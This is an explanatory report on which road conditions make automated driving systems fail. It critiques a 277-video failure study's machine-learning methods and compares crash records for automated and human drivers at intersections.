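# Which road and scene conditions make automated driving systems fail: intersections, unsigned rural roads, forks and work zones

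## How an automated car drives, and what counts as a failure

Automated driving means that sensors and software do some or all of the work of driving a car on public roads. It ranges from driver assistance, which steers and holds speed while the driver watches the road, to robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Engineers call the sensors and software together the automated driving stack. A 2025 study of 277 failure videos identified complex intersections, rural roads without signs, highway forks and roadworks as settings that stacks handle poorly. To judge that finding, a reader needs to know what a stack does from moment to moment and how its failures are recorded.

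### One left turn, step by step

Take a car that has to turn left at a traffic signal, across the oncoming lanes, in a country that drives on the right.

The stack has to work out where the car is, a step called localisation. Between tall buildings, satellite positioning can be off by several metres, a lane's width or more. Many stacks therefore compare camera and laser scanner data with a high-definition map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals. By matching kerbs, poles and lane lines to the map, the stack can tell which lane the car is in and how far it is from the stop line.

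The perception system detects and identifies objects, lanes, signs and signals. For a left turn, it has to find the signal that governs the turn (a separate one for traffic going straight often hangs beside it), the oncoming cars, and anyone stepping onto the crossing at the far side. The map stores the position of each signal and the lanes it governs, so the software can search just a small patch of the camera image for it. The map also stores the curve of the turn through the middle of the junction, where there may be no painted lines to follow. It does not show the current colour of the light or anything that has changed since the road was mapped.

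Prediction estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, such as whether the oncoming van will slow down or drive through on yellow. Route planning chooses the roads, exits and branches to the destination, and has already determined that the car should turn here. That decision has to reach the rest of the system early, because a car that has already passed the entry to the turn lane has no good options. Path planning picks the exact line and speed for the next few seconds, which may mean creeping forward, waiting for a gap or staying behind the stop line. Control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

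Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, describe a stack that divides the work in much the same way, though it is designed for German motorways rather than city junctions. Every 50 milliseconds the path planner receives a new map, the car's own position and motion, and a list of nearby objects with predictions for the next six seconds. It has 30 milliseconds to return a path. It does this by solving an optimisation problem over 120 steps of 50 milliseconds, rewarding progress along the road and penalising distance from the lane centre, closeness to obstacles and abrupt use of the controls. Avoiding a collision is a fixed constraint, but the planner may relax traffic rules and comfort limits in an emergency, for example by driving between two lanes. The controller then has to keep the car within 10 centimetres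 of the path at up to 30 km/h, and within 20 centimetres at motorway speeds.

The planner in this design may treat all the information it receives as current and correct. This assumption lets Conrad and Schildbach study the planner on its own, and also suggests why failures are hard to trace from outside. If perception misses a motorcycle behind an oncoming van, the planner will treat the gap as safe, and a bystander will see a reckless turn without being able to tell that the error began in perception.

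Some recent systems replace several of these steps with one trained network that turns sensor data into a path or directly into control commands. The network still has to solve the same problems at the junction. But an investigator may find no separate list of detected objects to check against the video, so it may make little sense to ask which step failed.

### Who is driving, and where

How a bad turn counts depends on who was supposed to be driving. The usual scale of automation runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses the scale to decide which crashes companies must report, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives working definitions. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, which this report calls driver assistance, controls both,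 but the human must supervise at all times. A Level 3 system does all the driving in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over when it asks. A Level 4 system, or driverless system, does not need a human ready to take over as long as it stays within set limits. A Level 5 system would drive without those limits.

The level depends on the role the design gives the human, whatever the human does. Under *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the standard that defines the levels, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that levels apply to features rather than whole cars, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same car can offer Level 2 on the motorway and no automation in a car park.

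A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A robotaxi company might keep its cars on city streets it has mapped, below a certain speed, and take them off the road in fog. Regulators can also tighten these limits. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can shrink a fleet's domain by area, road type or weather, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

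A driverless fleet can therefore avoid unsigned country roads entirely, whereas the owner of a car with driver assistance may be able to switch it on outside the conditions it was built for. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US crashes, has urged carmakers since 2017 to build in safeguards against this, and NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still lists that recommendation as open. Failures on country roads may thus be absent from a robotaxi company's record and common in that of a driver-assistance system, whichever system drives better.

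### Four records of failure

Suppose the left turn goes wrong. Whether anyone hears of it depends on how badly it went, and on who was operating the car.

The mildest failures are micro accidents, the video study's term for abnormal but not disastrous events such as a sudden brake or a wrong lane change. No one is required to report them, and they become known when someone films them and shares the video. The record therefore omits events that happened off camera and most uneventful drives. The footage shows what the car did and, at best, a dashboard display of what the driving system had detected.

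A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during a drive, started by the system or by the human. Since 2014 California has required companies with testing permits to report disengagements every year, and the latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports exclude driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. They also exclude systems below Level 3, such as driver assistance in privately owned cars, and all driving under the deployment permits that companies need for commercial service, such as paid robotaxi trips. Test drivers differ in how early they step in, and the DMV does not intend the reports for comparing companies.

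California's 2026 rules replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures, miles driven, hard braking and "immobilisations", though California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) notes that some provisions take effect in stages. An immobilisation is a driverless car stuck in a live traffic lane until a human drives or retrieves it. The DMV used to learn of these from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly paper. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. Hard braking, the nearest official counterpart to a micro accident, means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or longer. Companies have to report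 it only for test vehicles, and only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many city junctions.

NHTSA keeps a national record of crashes involving these systems. Named manufacturers and operators must report a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the outcome was serious enough. For Level 2 driver assistance, that means a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The threshold is lower for Level 3 and above, where tow-aways, property damage over $1,000 and some less costly collisions also count. A bad turn that bends a bumper would therefore usually be recorded if a robotaxi made it, but not if a car using Level 2 did.

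NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges gaps in its data. Companies do not have to report how far their cars drove, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. Makers of driver-assistance systems may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them, so a maker whose cars transmit detailed data can look worse than one whose cars do not. The NTSB found that Ford had no way to learn about reportable crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Without the last two, it is much harder to study how road conditions contribute to crashes.

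A reported crash is not necessarily a failure of the automated driving system, either. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation*, Espeland (2026) sorted 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which a Level 4 or 5 system had been engaged within the 30-second window. Among the 1,437 that involved light vehicles, rear-end collisions were the largest group, at 31%. In 303 cases, vehicles travelling the same way sideswiped each other, and in 94% of those the other vehicle struck the automated one. Several narratives describe a robotaxi standing at the kerb while a passenger opens a door into passing traffic. Espeland, who works at NHTSA, draws no safety conclusions from the figures. The reporting threshold is an odd one for this report's purposes, because the database includes the opened door but leaves out a turn into the wrong lane that hits nothing.

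Recalls and defect investigations are the fourth record. Manufacturers must recall vehicles or equipment with a safety defect, and NHTSA can open an investigation on any relevant information, including incidents without a crash. These files are the most likely to contain an explanation of how a system failed. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a centre divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting itself off. The investigation found that a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's position. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles. NHTSA also investigated Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company at the time, over inappropriate hard braking and the rear-end collisions that followed, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Weaknesses that nobody has complained about, or that a company does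 not regard as safety defects, do not appear in these files.

### When nothing is broken

Pony.ai's rounding error was a fault because the software did something its designers had not intended. Many failures at junctions and roadworks happen even though every part works as designed, because the design is inadequate for the situation. The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published as *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without any such malfunction, for example because the system cannot perceive its surroundings correctly.

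This report uses two terms from ISO 21448. A triggering condition is a circumstance on the road that exposes a weakness in the system. A functional insufficiency is the weakness itself, a limit of design or performance rather than a broken part. If the car makes the left turn late on a winter afternoon, with the sun just above the signal, the low sun is the triggering condition and the camera's inability to read a signal against it is the functional insufficiency. The camera has the same limit at noon, when it does no harm. Even in low sun, an accident happens only if the stack acts on a wrong reading and somebody is in the way.

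That is a performance insufficiency. Conrad and Schildbach also describe insufficiencies of specification, such as a motorway system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it in the requirements. The two need different fixes, since a better camera or a second type of sensor may solve the glare but won't help with a sign missing from the requirements. A company can also narrow the operational design domain, which removes the trigger without fixing the weakness.

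ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, including a Level 2 driver not paying attention. If the driver of the car in the low sun is looking at a phone, the misread signal and the lack of supervision both contribute to a crash, but the crash report may record only that the system was engaged.

The harder task for developers is finding triggers they have not thought of. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The standard is meant to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Developers have long known about low sun and can test for it, but they may not know about an odd arrangement of cones across a turn lane until a car encounters it, which is why the standard also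 covers monitoring cars already on the road.

Faults and insufficiencies can be hard to separate. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies the ways cameras, radar and similar sensors go wrong, describes a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. The crack is a hardware fault, but the moisture comes from the weather. On a damp evening, that camera might miss the same signal as the healthy camera facing the sun, and the two failures could look identical on video.

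## What a study of 277 failure videos found

The 2025 video study searched five video platforms for user-uploaded clips of micro accidents. It gathered 490 and kept 277 for analysis.

The researchers sorted the 277 clips into four types of event. In 85, the car failed to hold its lane steadily, for example by swaying or shaking the steering wheel. In 118, it did something risky across several lanes, usually while changing lanes or turning. Another 55 show emergency braking or a sudden move to avoid an obstacle, and the other 19 show the car breaking a traffic rule.

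They then coded each clip on 15 variables. Some cover the weather, the type of road, the number of cars, and whether the car was following its lane or at an intersection. Others cover mistakes by the automated driving system. One of these records whether computer vision made no error, misread an object or misread a lane line, and another covers wrong routes and bad lane changes. The remaining variables describe the car's response, such as whether it warned the driver, slowed or braked hard, and whether that response was reasonable.

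### Predicting the type of failure

The researchers trained a classifier called XGBoost to predict a clip's event type from its codes. XGBoost builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the remaining errors. The researchers limited each tree to four checks in a row, such as whether the road was crowded. Training ran for 30 rounds, and each round applied only 7% of its correction, a common precaution against memorising a small data set. To test the model, they split the clips into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group.

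The XGBoost model classified 73.68% of the clips correctly, or about 204. Always answering "risky multi-lane action" would get 118 right, or 42.6%, so using the codes added roughly 86 correct answers. The choice of XGBoost made little difference. LightGBM, a similar method, reached 73.60%, a gap of less than one clip, and a single decision tree reached 70%.

A second score, macro-F1, is lower, at 56.10%. F1 combines the share of clips labelled as a given type that really belong to it with the share of clips of that type that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages F1 equally over the four types, so the 19 rule violations matter as much as the 118 risky multi-lane actions. Always guessing the most common type would score about 15%, so the model again does much better than guessing. But the gap between its 73.68% accuracy and its 56.10% macro-F1 suggests that it did badly on at least one of the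 smaller types. If it had recognised no rule violations, the other three types would need an average F1 of about 75% to produce the reported figure, which is close to the model's overall accuracy. Other patterns of error could give the same average. Still, any result for rule violations is fragile because there are only 19 examples, with one or two in each test group.

### How SHAP divides the credit

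The researchers mainly wanted to know which codes drove the predictions, so they used SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced this method, which gives each input an importance value for a particular prediction. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its players.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives a 20% chance of emergency braking when it has no information about a clip. Adding that the road is crowded raises the chance to 35%. Adding instead that the stack misread an object raises it to 50%. With both facts, the chance is 75%.

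How much of the 55-point rise belongs to the crowded road? That depends on the order. When the crowd comes first it adds 15 points and the misread object adds 40. When the misread object comes first it adds 30 and the crowd adds 25. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives the crowd 20 points and the misread object 35, and the two sum to 55. (In practice SHAP often works on the model's internal score instead of a percentage, but the arithmetic is the same.)

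The video study repeated this for every clip and every event type with all 15 variables. A positive value means the variable pushed the prediction towards that event type, and a negative value means it pushed the prediction away from it. Averaging the absolute values over all clips ranks the variables by influence.

### Findings by event type

| Event type | Clips | What the model linked to it | What the car typically did |
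| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable lane keeping | 85 | Road type, unclear lane lines, blocked camera | Warned the driver, mostly by sound |
| Risky multi-lane action | 118 | Rural roads, unclear lane lines, blocked camera, wrong route or lane choice | Nothing; the driver stepped in |
| Emergency braking | 55 | Many cars, misread people, vehicles, obstacles or signs | Slowed or braked, not always sensibly |
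| Rule violation | 19 | Urban roads, wrong route or lane choice | Nothing |

Vision errors ranked among the top three variables for every type of failure except rule violations, and they mattered most for emergency braking. Whether the car was in its lane or at an intersection was also an important predictor. The number of cars affected only emergency braking, and road type had no significant effect on it.

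The researchers concluded from these results that congestion hampers computer vision, that sign recognition and route planning are immature, and that automated driving systems perform poorly at complex intersections, in rural areas without signs, at highway forks and in roadworks.

### A sample made only of failures

Every clip in the study shows a failure, so the model learned how kinds of failure differ from each other but not how failed drives differ from successful ones. The two comparisons can give opposite results.

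Suppose a system makes 40 errors in every 10,000 miles of city driving, 10 of them wrong lane changes, and 10 errors in every 10,000 miles of country driving, 5 of them wrong lane changes. The country roads have fewer errors and fewer wrong lane changes per mile. But wrong lane changes make up half of the country errors and a quarter of the city errors, so a model trained only on errors will link rural roads to wrong lane changes and give them a positive SHAP value. The real figures may be nothing like these, but the 277 clips cannot rule them out because they include no data on exposure, meaning how much driving people did on each kind of road.

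The same problem undermines the study's result on weather. Bad weather had a negative SHAP value for risky multi-lane actions, which the researchers took to mean that it did not cause them. But the four types divide up a fixed set of clips, so anything that makes one type more likely must make another less likely. If rain mostly causes lane-keeping trouble, a rainy clip is less likely to show a bad lane change, even if rain makes bad lane changes more frequent per mile.

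Neither mistake is unique to this study. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that most methods like SHAP measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that reading the scores as causes requires assumptions researchers rarely state. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists the belief that SHAP reveals real-world relationships as a common misreading. In the video study, the reference is in effect an average failure, so the scores cannot show what makes an ordinary drive go wrong.

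Exposure figures are hard to get, even for the carmaker. *Article 39*, Tesla's case to European regulators for approving its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system in 2025. More than 700 million of those were on North American roads other than highways, including over 400 million on urban collector roads and over 80 million on local access roads. The road classes do not separate out rural roads. Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for congestion, weather, time of day or the frequency of construction zones. The report does not give the mileage needed to turn the video study's claims about traffic and roadworks into rates.

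### Who uploads a video

The clips are not a fair sample of failures. The researchers acknowledge that drivers may prefer to upload videos in which the system, not the human, is at fault, and that this could affect the SHAP values. They also note that the collection is limited and that the footage lacks the driver's state, the driver's reactions afterwards and the responses of surrounding vehicles.

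Widely shared videos are also a skewed sample. *CROWD* (2026), which describes a dataset of ordinary urban driving, notes that popular dashcam clips tend to be chosen for entertainment and lean towards crashes, near misses and confrontations. The dataset avoids such clips and uses long continuous recordings, often over 40 minutes. A swerve across three lanes makes a better video than a car missing its turn on an empty country road and carrying on, which may partly explain why risky multi-lane actions are the largest group.

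Publicity can also change what people report. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA closed its inquiry into Teslas that slowed suddenly with nothing ahead, which drivers call phantom braking. Complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, and NHTSA noted that they coincided with a recall, the opening of its inquiry and media stories. By 2025, complaints had fallen to 19 a year. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, so waning interest may not fully explain the decline. Tesla counted 25,731 incidents, compared with 1,182 reported to NHTSA. A video platform is a less formal channel than either, and nobody knows what fraction of failures is posted there.

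### Codes that give away the answer

Some of the model's accuracy comes from codes that nearly repeat the event type, so it is not surprising that they predict it. One variable records whether the car slowed or braked hard, and one of the types is emergency braking. Another records a wrong lane change or turn, and the largest type consists mostly of problems during lane changes and turns.

Statisticians call this leakage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) lists using a feature that is a proxy for the outcome as an error. In medicine, *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies, some of which predicted the disease from the same blood measurements that doctors use to define it. The average reported accuracy was 95.48% in studies with high leakage and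 80.2% in those with none.

An inflated accuracy score does less harm in the video study than it would in a clinic, because the study doesn't forecast anything, but it is a problem for the explanation. SHAP divides credit for the prediction among the codes, so a code that is almost equivalent to the type of failure will take a large share and leave less for the road conditions under investigation. The researchers could test this by dropping the suspect codes and refitting the model. If accuracy then fell close to 42.6%, the surroundings would explain very little about the type of failure.

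Variables that occur together cause a related problem. Rural roads tend to have worse lane markings, so in many clips the two codes give nearly the same information. Sarpong and Commey explain that the two main ways of computing Shapley values agree when the inputs are independent but can otherwise divide the credit differently. Whether the analysis attributes a bad turn to rural roads or faint lines may therefore depend partly on the software's settings.

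The way the researchers number the categories can affect how important a feature appears. The study codes road type from 0 to 5, as though the types lay on a scale. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose age appears important when the model's inputs list it in years, but less important when they group it into bands.

The model linked emergency braking to crowded roads and, separately, to vision errors. Neither result establishes the claim that congestion hampers computer vision. More cars give a driving system more reasons to brake, and some of that braking may have been correct. To test the claim, the researchers would need to compare how often vision errors occur on crowded and empty roads, in both successful and failed drives.

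### Where the four settings come from

The study's coding supports some of its four difficult settings much better than others. Intersections have the best support, because one variable records whether the car was at an intersection, and that variable ranked high. However, it does not distinguish complex intersections from simple ones.

The study has a code for rural roads but none for missing signs. It also uses a single code for misread people, vehicles, obstacles and signs, so its model could not have found a weakness specific to signs. Another variable combines choosing a wrong route, which is a route planning error, with changing lanes badly, which may come from path planning, a different part of the driving system. The model therefore could not have isolated route planning failures either.

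The study uses one code for forks, roundabouts and ramps, so a result for that code could come from any of them, though roundabouts and motorway splits demand very different driving. It has no variable for roadworks. The researchers write that the difficult scenes often involved construction fences, sharp turns and forks, but this seems to be an observation from watching the clips.

The researchers studied 277 failures and probably noticed something real, and an engineer would expect trouble in all four settings on their list. But the inclusion of missing signs and roadworks rests on the researchers' impressions, and the machine learning adds no evidence for either.

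### The online survey, and the wrong level

The researchers also tested whether people can anticipate these failures. They picked 40 clips at random and made a second version of each that stopped 0.4 seconds before the event, their estimate of the time a driver needs to notice and judge a risk. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched one video and answered questions for 50 cents. In 61 of the 189 valid responses to the shortened clips, a little under a third, the viewer expected an event.

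This may be bad news for supervision, but the survey included no uneventful drives for comparison. A respondent who expected trouble in every video would have scored perfectly, so the figure cannot separate people who read the road well from people who are merely nervous. Watching a 30-second video is also a different task from sitting behind the wheel. A more useful finding is that viewers rated an event as more likely when the clip showed misread lane lines (4.78 on a seven-point scale, against 3.94 with no vision error), so they do seem to respond when the problem is visible.

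The instructions to respondents described Level 3 as "the automated system drives and the driver monitors", but constant monitoring is the driver's job at Level 2, not Level 3. The study also names Tesla as a company that has adopted Level 3, although Tesla states in *Article 39* that it designed the system as Level 2. NHTSA also treats it as Level 2 in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The California DMV found the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading because cars with these features cannot operate as autonomous vehicles (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). China did not allow Level 3 cars on its public roads until December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* (2025), four months after the video study appeared. Most of the clips therefore probably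 show driver assistance.

The automation level changes what some of the results mean. The researchers found that the cars did nothing during risky multi-lane actions and rule violations, and concluded that the systems lack a coherent strategy for intervening. A Level 3 system that made a dangerous lane change without asking the driver to take over would have failed at its main safety duty. With a Level 2 system, the driver is responsible for noticing and correcting the error, so a clip of a driver grabbing the wheel shows a software mistake that the driver's supervision caught.

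## Intersections: turns, right of way and lane choice

Of the four settings on the video study's list, intersections had the best support, but clips of failures alone could not show whether automated cars do worse there than people. Crash records come closer to answering that. The share of crashes that happen at intersections is about twice as high for automated cars as for human drivers. Yet Waymo's driverless fleet has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles on crossing paths than human drivers would have over the same distance. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of each group's crashes and the second is a comparison of crashes per distance driven.

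### A left turn in numbers

A left turn is hardest when it is unprotected, with no green arrow to give the turning car priority over oncoming traffic. Within a few seconds, the driving system has to predict where the oncoming cars will be, give way to them, choose a gap and stay in its lane where the markings stop.

On a street with a 50 km/h limit and two oncoming lanes, a turning car has stopped inside the junction. It has to travel 4 metres to the edge of the oncoming lanes, about 8 metres across them on a curve, and another 5 metres to get its rear bumper out of the way, 17 metres in all. Pulling away at 2 metres per second squared, which most passengers would find normal, it needs 4.1 seconds. With a one-second margin, the gap has to last 5.1 seconds, and a car doing 50 km/h covers 71 metres in that time. So the turning car can go if the nearest oncoming car is more than 71 metres away,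 provided the software has estimated the oncoming car's speed correctly.

If the oncoming driver is actually doing 65 km/h, that car arrives after 3.9 seconds, when the last metre and a half of the turning car is still in the oncoming lane. A speed error of 15 km/h, at a range of about 14 car lengths, uses up the whole margin.

When the light turns yellow, a turning car also has to predict whether an oncoming driver will stop, before the oncoming car's motion shows it. A driver at 50 km/h who takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 46 metres to stop. A driver who is 40 metres away at that speed when the light changes will probably carry on and reach the junction in 2.9 seconds.

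People often make the turn easier by creeping forward. If the car is already at the edge of the oncoming lanes and rolling at 2 metres per second when the gap opens, it covers the remaining 13 metres in 2.7 seconds, and a gap of about 52 metres is enough. But if the gap closes, the car has to stop again just after it seemed to be going, and the driver behind may already have started to follow.

The car must also finish the turn in the correct lane, which may be 15 or 20 metres away when it begins to steer. If it cuts the corner by a lane's width, it ends up facing oncoming traffic. It must also choose the correct lane before the junction, because a car that goes straight on from a turn-only lane can hit the traffic beside it on the far side.

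### Where the crashes happen

*Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues, 2026) compared 555 crashes involving Waymo and Cruise cars with 39,270 crashes involving human-driven ones. The automated crashes came from California's collision reports for 2014 to 2023 and NHTSA's national reports for 2021 to 2023, excluding duplicates and crashes during manual driving. The human crashes came from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes, for 2016 to 2021, and were limited to urban crashes in the western states to match where the automated cars drove.

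They found that 68.5% of the crashes involving automated cars happened at intersections, compared with 34.9% of those involving human drivers. The mix of signals, stop signs and other controls at those intersections was similar in both groups, so the researchers concluded that intersections in general, rather than one kind of control, are much more challenging for automated cars than for human drivers.

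They also caution that such differences do not show how safe automated cars are compared with human-driven ones, and that caution deserves more weight than the conclusion. The human sample covers urban roads of all kinds, including freeways, where a driver may go several miles without reaching an intersection. Waymo did not operate on freeways between 2021 and 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's account of a later study. A fleet that stays on city streets passes through far more intersections per mile, so a larger share of its crashes would happen there even if it handled them as well as human drivers do.

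Reporting rules also make intersections more prominent in automated-vehicle crash data than in police data on human drivers, because automated-vehicle companies have to report minor bumps that two private drivers would settle at the roadside. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, estimated in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that only 22% of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged were likely serious enough for someone to report to the police. Minor bumps tend to happen where cars queue, such as at intersections. Andriola and colleagues found one cluster of crashes only among the automated cars, in which both vehicles had stopped, often at a red light, and then the one behind rolled forward into the automated car. Of these crashes, 95.7% were at intersections. Police-reported data on human drivers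 would miss most crashes like these.

### Who hits whom

Andriola and colleagues also compared how the crashes unfolded. They converted each one into an ordered list of events, such as "car 1 stops, car 2 hits car 1", and measured the difference between two crashes by counting the changes needed to turn one list into the other. An algorithm then grouped similar lists.

In the human-driver dataset, most turning crashes were angle collisions with a vehicle coming from another direction (60.7% of right-turn crashes and 68.9% of left-turn crashes). The automated cars had 76 turning crashes, most of them rear-end collisions (88.9% in right turns and 83.3% in left turns). Left-turn crashes made up 7.5% of all crashes for automated cars and 13.7% for human drivers.

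One Waymo report describes almost exactly the problem with creeping. The car moved off when the light turned green, then stopped to let oncoming traffic through, and the driver following it hit its bumper at about 5 mph. Andriola and colleagues call this a violated expectancy, because the driver behind expected the car to keep going. The share of turning crashes has fallen in recent years, which they think may reflect better software.

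In another 36 of the automated crashes, the vehicles were on crossing paths. In 21 of these, the most common sequence, another driver ran a stop sign or red light and hit an automated car that was going straight. The researchers take this as a sign that automated cars should anticipate such drivers better. That may be true, but the figures can't show it, because they leave out every red-light runner whom an automated car avoided.

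*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA analysis, found a similar pattern in a larger set of crashes. It used the same 1,437 light-vehicle crashes that Espeland, also at NHTSA, presented a few weeks later. The three crash types people tend to associate with intersections were rare. Collisions between vehicles going straight on crossing roads made up 4%, turns across another vehicle's path 3%, and turns into another vehicle's path 2%. The automated car was in front in 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes. When another vehicle rear-ended an automated car without a safety driver, the automated car had already stopped in 78% of cases and was slowing down in 9%. Sudden braking therefore can't explain most of these crashes, although the car may have stopped somewhere unexpected before it was hit.

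Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in rear-end crashes with an injury, an air bag deployment or a tow, driverless cars were the striking car about once for every eight times they were struck, a ratio of 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers in general is 1, because a rear-end crash between two human-driven cars has one striking car and one struck car. Jang also found that in crashes where a vehicle turned into another's path, the automated car was stationary at impact 41.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for a human-driven car in the same position.

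An automated car can be at fault even when another vehicle hits it. Andriola and colleagues describe a driverless Cruise car that entered an intersection on a green light and was hit by a fire truck with its emergency lights on. The car should have given way to the truck. Jang had a language model read the crash narratives, which the companies write, and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7. Jang therefore based the ratio on the recorded contact points instead of the narratives.

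### Twice the odds in a turn?

An older case-control study, published by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding in *Nature Communications* in 2024, seems to contradict all this. According to Jang's summary, it compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 human-driven crashes under matched conditions. The automated vehicles did better in most scenarios, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent in turns. People have quoted the turning figure as evidence that automated cars turn twice as dangerously as humans.

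That comparison includes only crashes, so, like the video study, it has no count of turns completed safely. An odds ratio of 1.98 also means that the share of crashes that happened in turns was less than twice as high for automated vehicles as for human drivers. If 10 in every 100 human crashes happened in a turn, the odds would be 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 1.98 would give a share of about 18 in 100 for automated vehicles (ignoring the matching, which complicates the calculation).

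Jang's figures seem to show the opposite. The share of crashes that were turn-across-path, such as a left turn in front of an oncoming car, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which minor crashes Jang excluded and how Jang weighted the human sample. Jang does not try to reconcile the two studies, but their different definitions may explain much of the gap. A Waymo that stops halfway through a left turn and is bumped from behind has crashed while turning, but this is not a turn-across-path crash. If most automated turning crashes are of that kind, as Andriola and colleagues found, turning crashes can be over-represented even though turn-across-path crashes are rare.

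The studies also included different vehicles. Abdel-Aty and Ding pooled driver assistance with higher levels of automation, whereas Jang kept only cars with no driver on board. In *Driving with Influence*, Astle and Haus (2026) compared 657 driver-assistance crashes with 715 crashes of higher-level systems and found that the vehicles' movements before impact and the type of collision were among the clearest differences.

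Jang's turning result relies on crash types that a language model assigned from the narratives, and the federal records have no field that could check its turn-across-path labels. As a test, Jang counted every crash with another vehicle in which either one was making a left turn or U-turn as a turn-across-path crash. In the unweighted comparisons, the driverless share of these crashes was 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. After Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the places where driverless cars operate, it rose to 1.24 times the human share. The test deliberately overcounts turn-across-path crashes, so it doesn't refute the result, but it shows that the result depends on the model's labels being accurate.

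### Crashes per mile

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver. The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and used police reports and traffic counts to calculate how many of each type human drivers would have had over the same distance. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. For those in which someone reported an injury, the reduction was 96%, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*.

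Waymo has since extended the comparison to 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026, on its safety data page, and the intersection figure is still 96%. The table shows the larger groups of injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection, between vehicles | 340 | 13 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 139 | 73 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 | −93% |
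| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 57 | 11 | −81% |
| Cyclist | 56 | 9 | −84% |

The crash types describe how the vehicles collided, not where. When a driver hits a Waymo from behind at a red light, the crash belongs in the front-to-rear row even though it happened at an intersection. The two opening figures are consistent because they count different things. Andriola and colleagues counted crashes by location, and many of their intersection crashes were low-speed bumps from behind. Waymo's intersection row covers crashes between vehicles whose paths crossed, the type that the left-turn calculation is meant to avoid.

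The crash mix also changes when some types almost disappear. Based on Waymo's overall rates, intersection crashes would make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, but they make up only about 8% of Waymo's. The number of front-to-rear crashes also fell, but by less than other crashes, so their share rose from 16% to nearly half.

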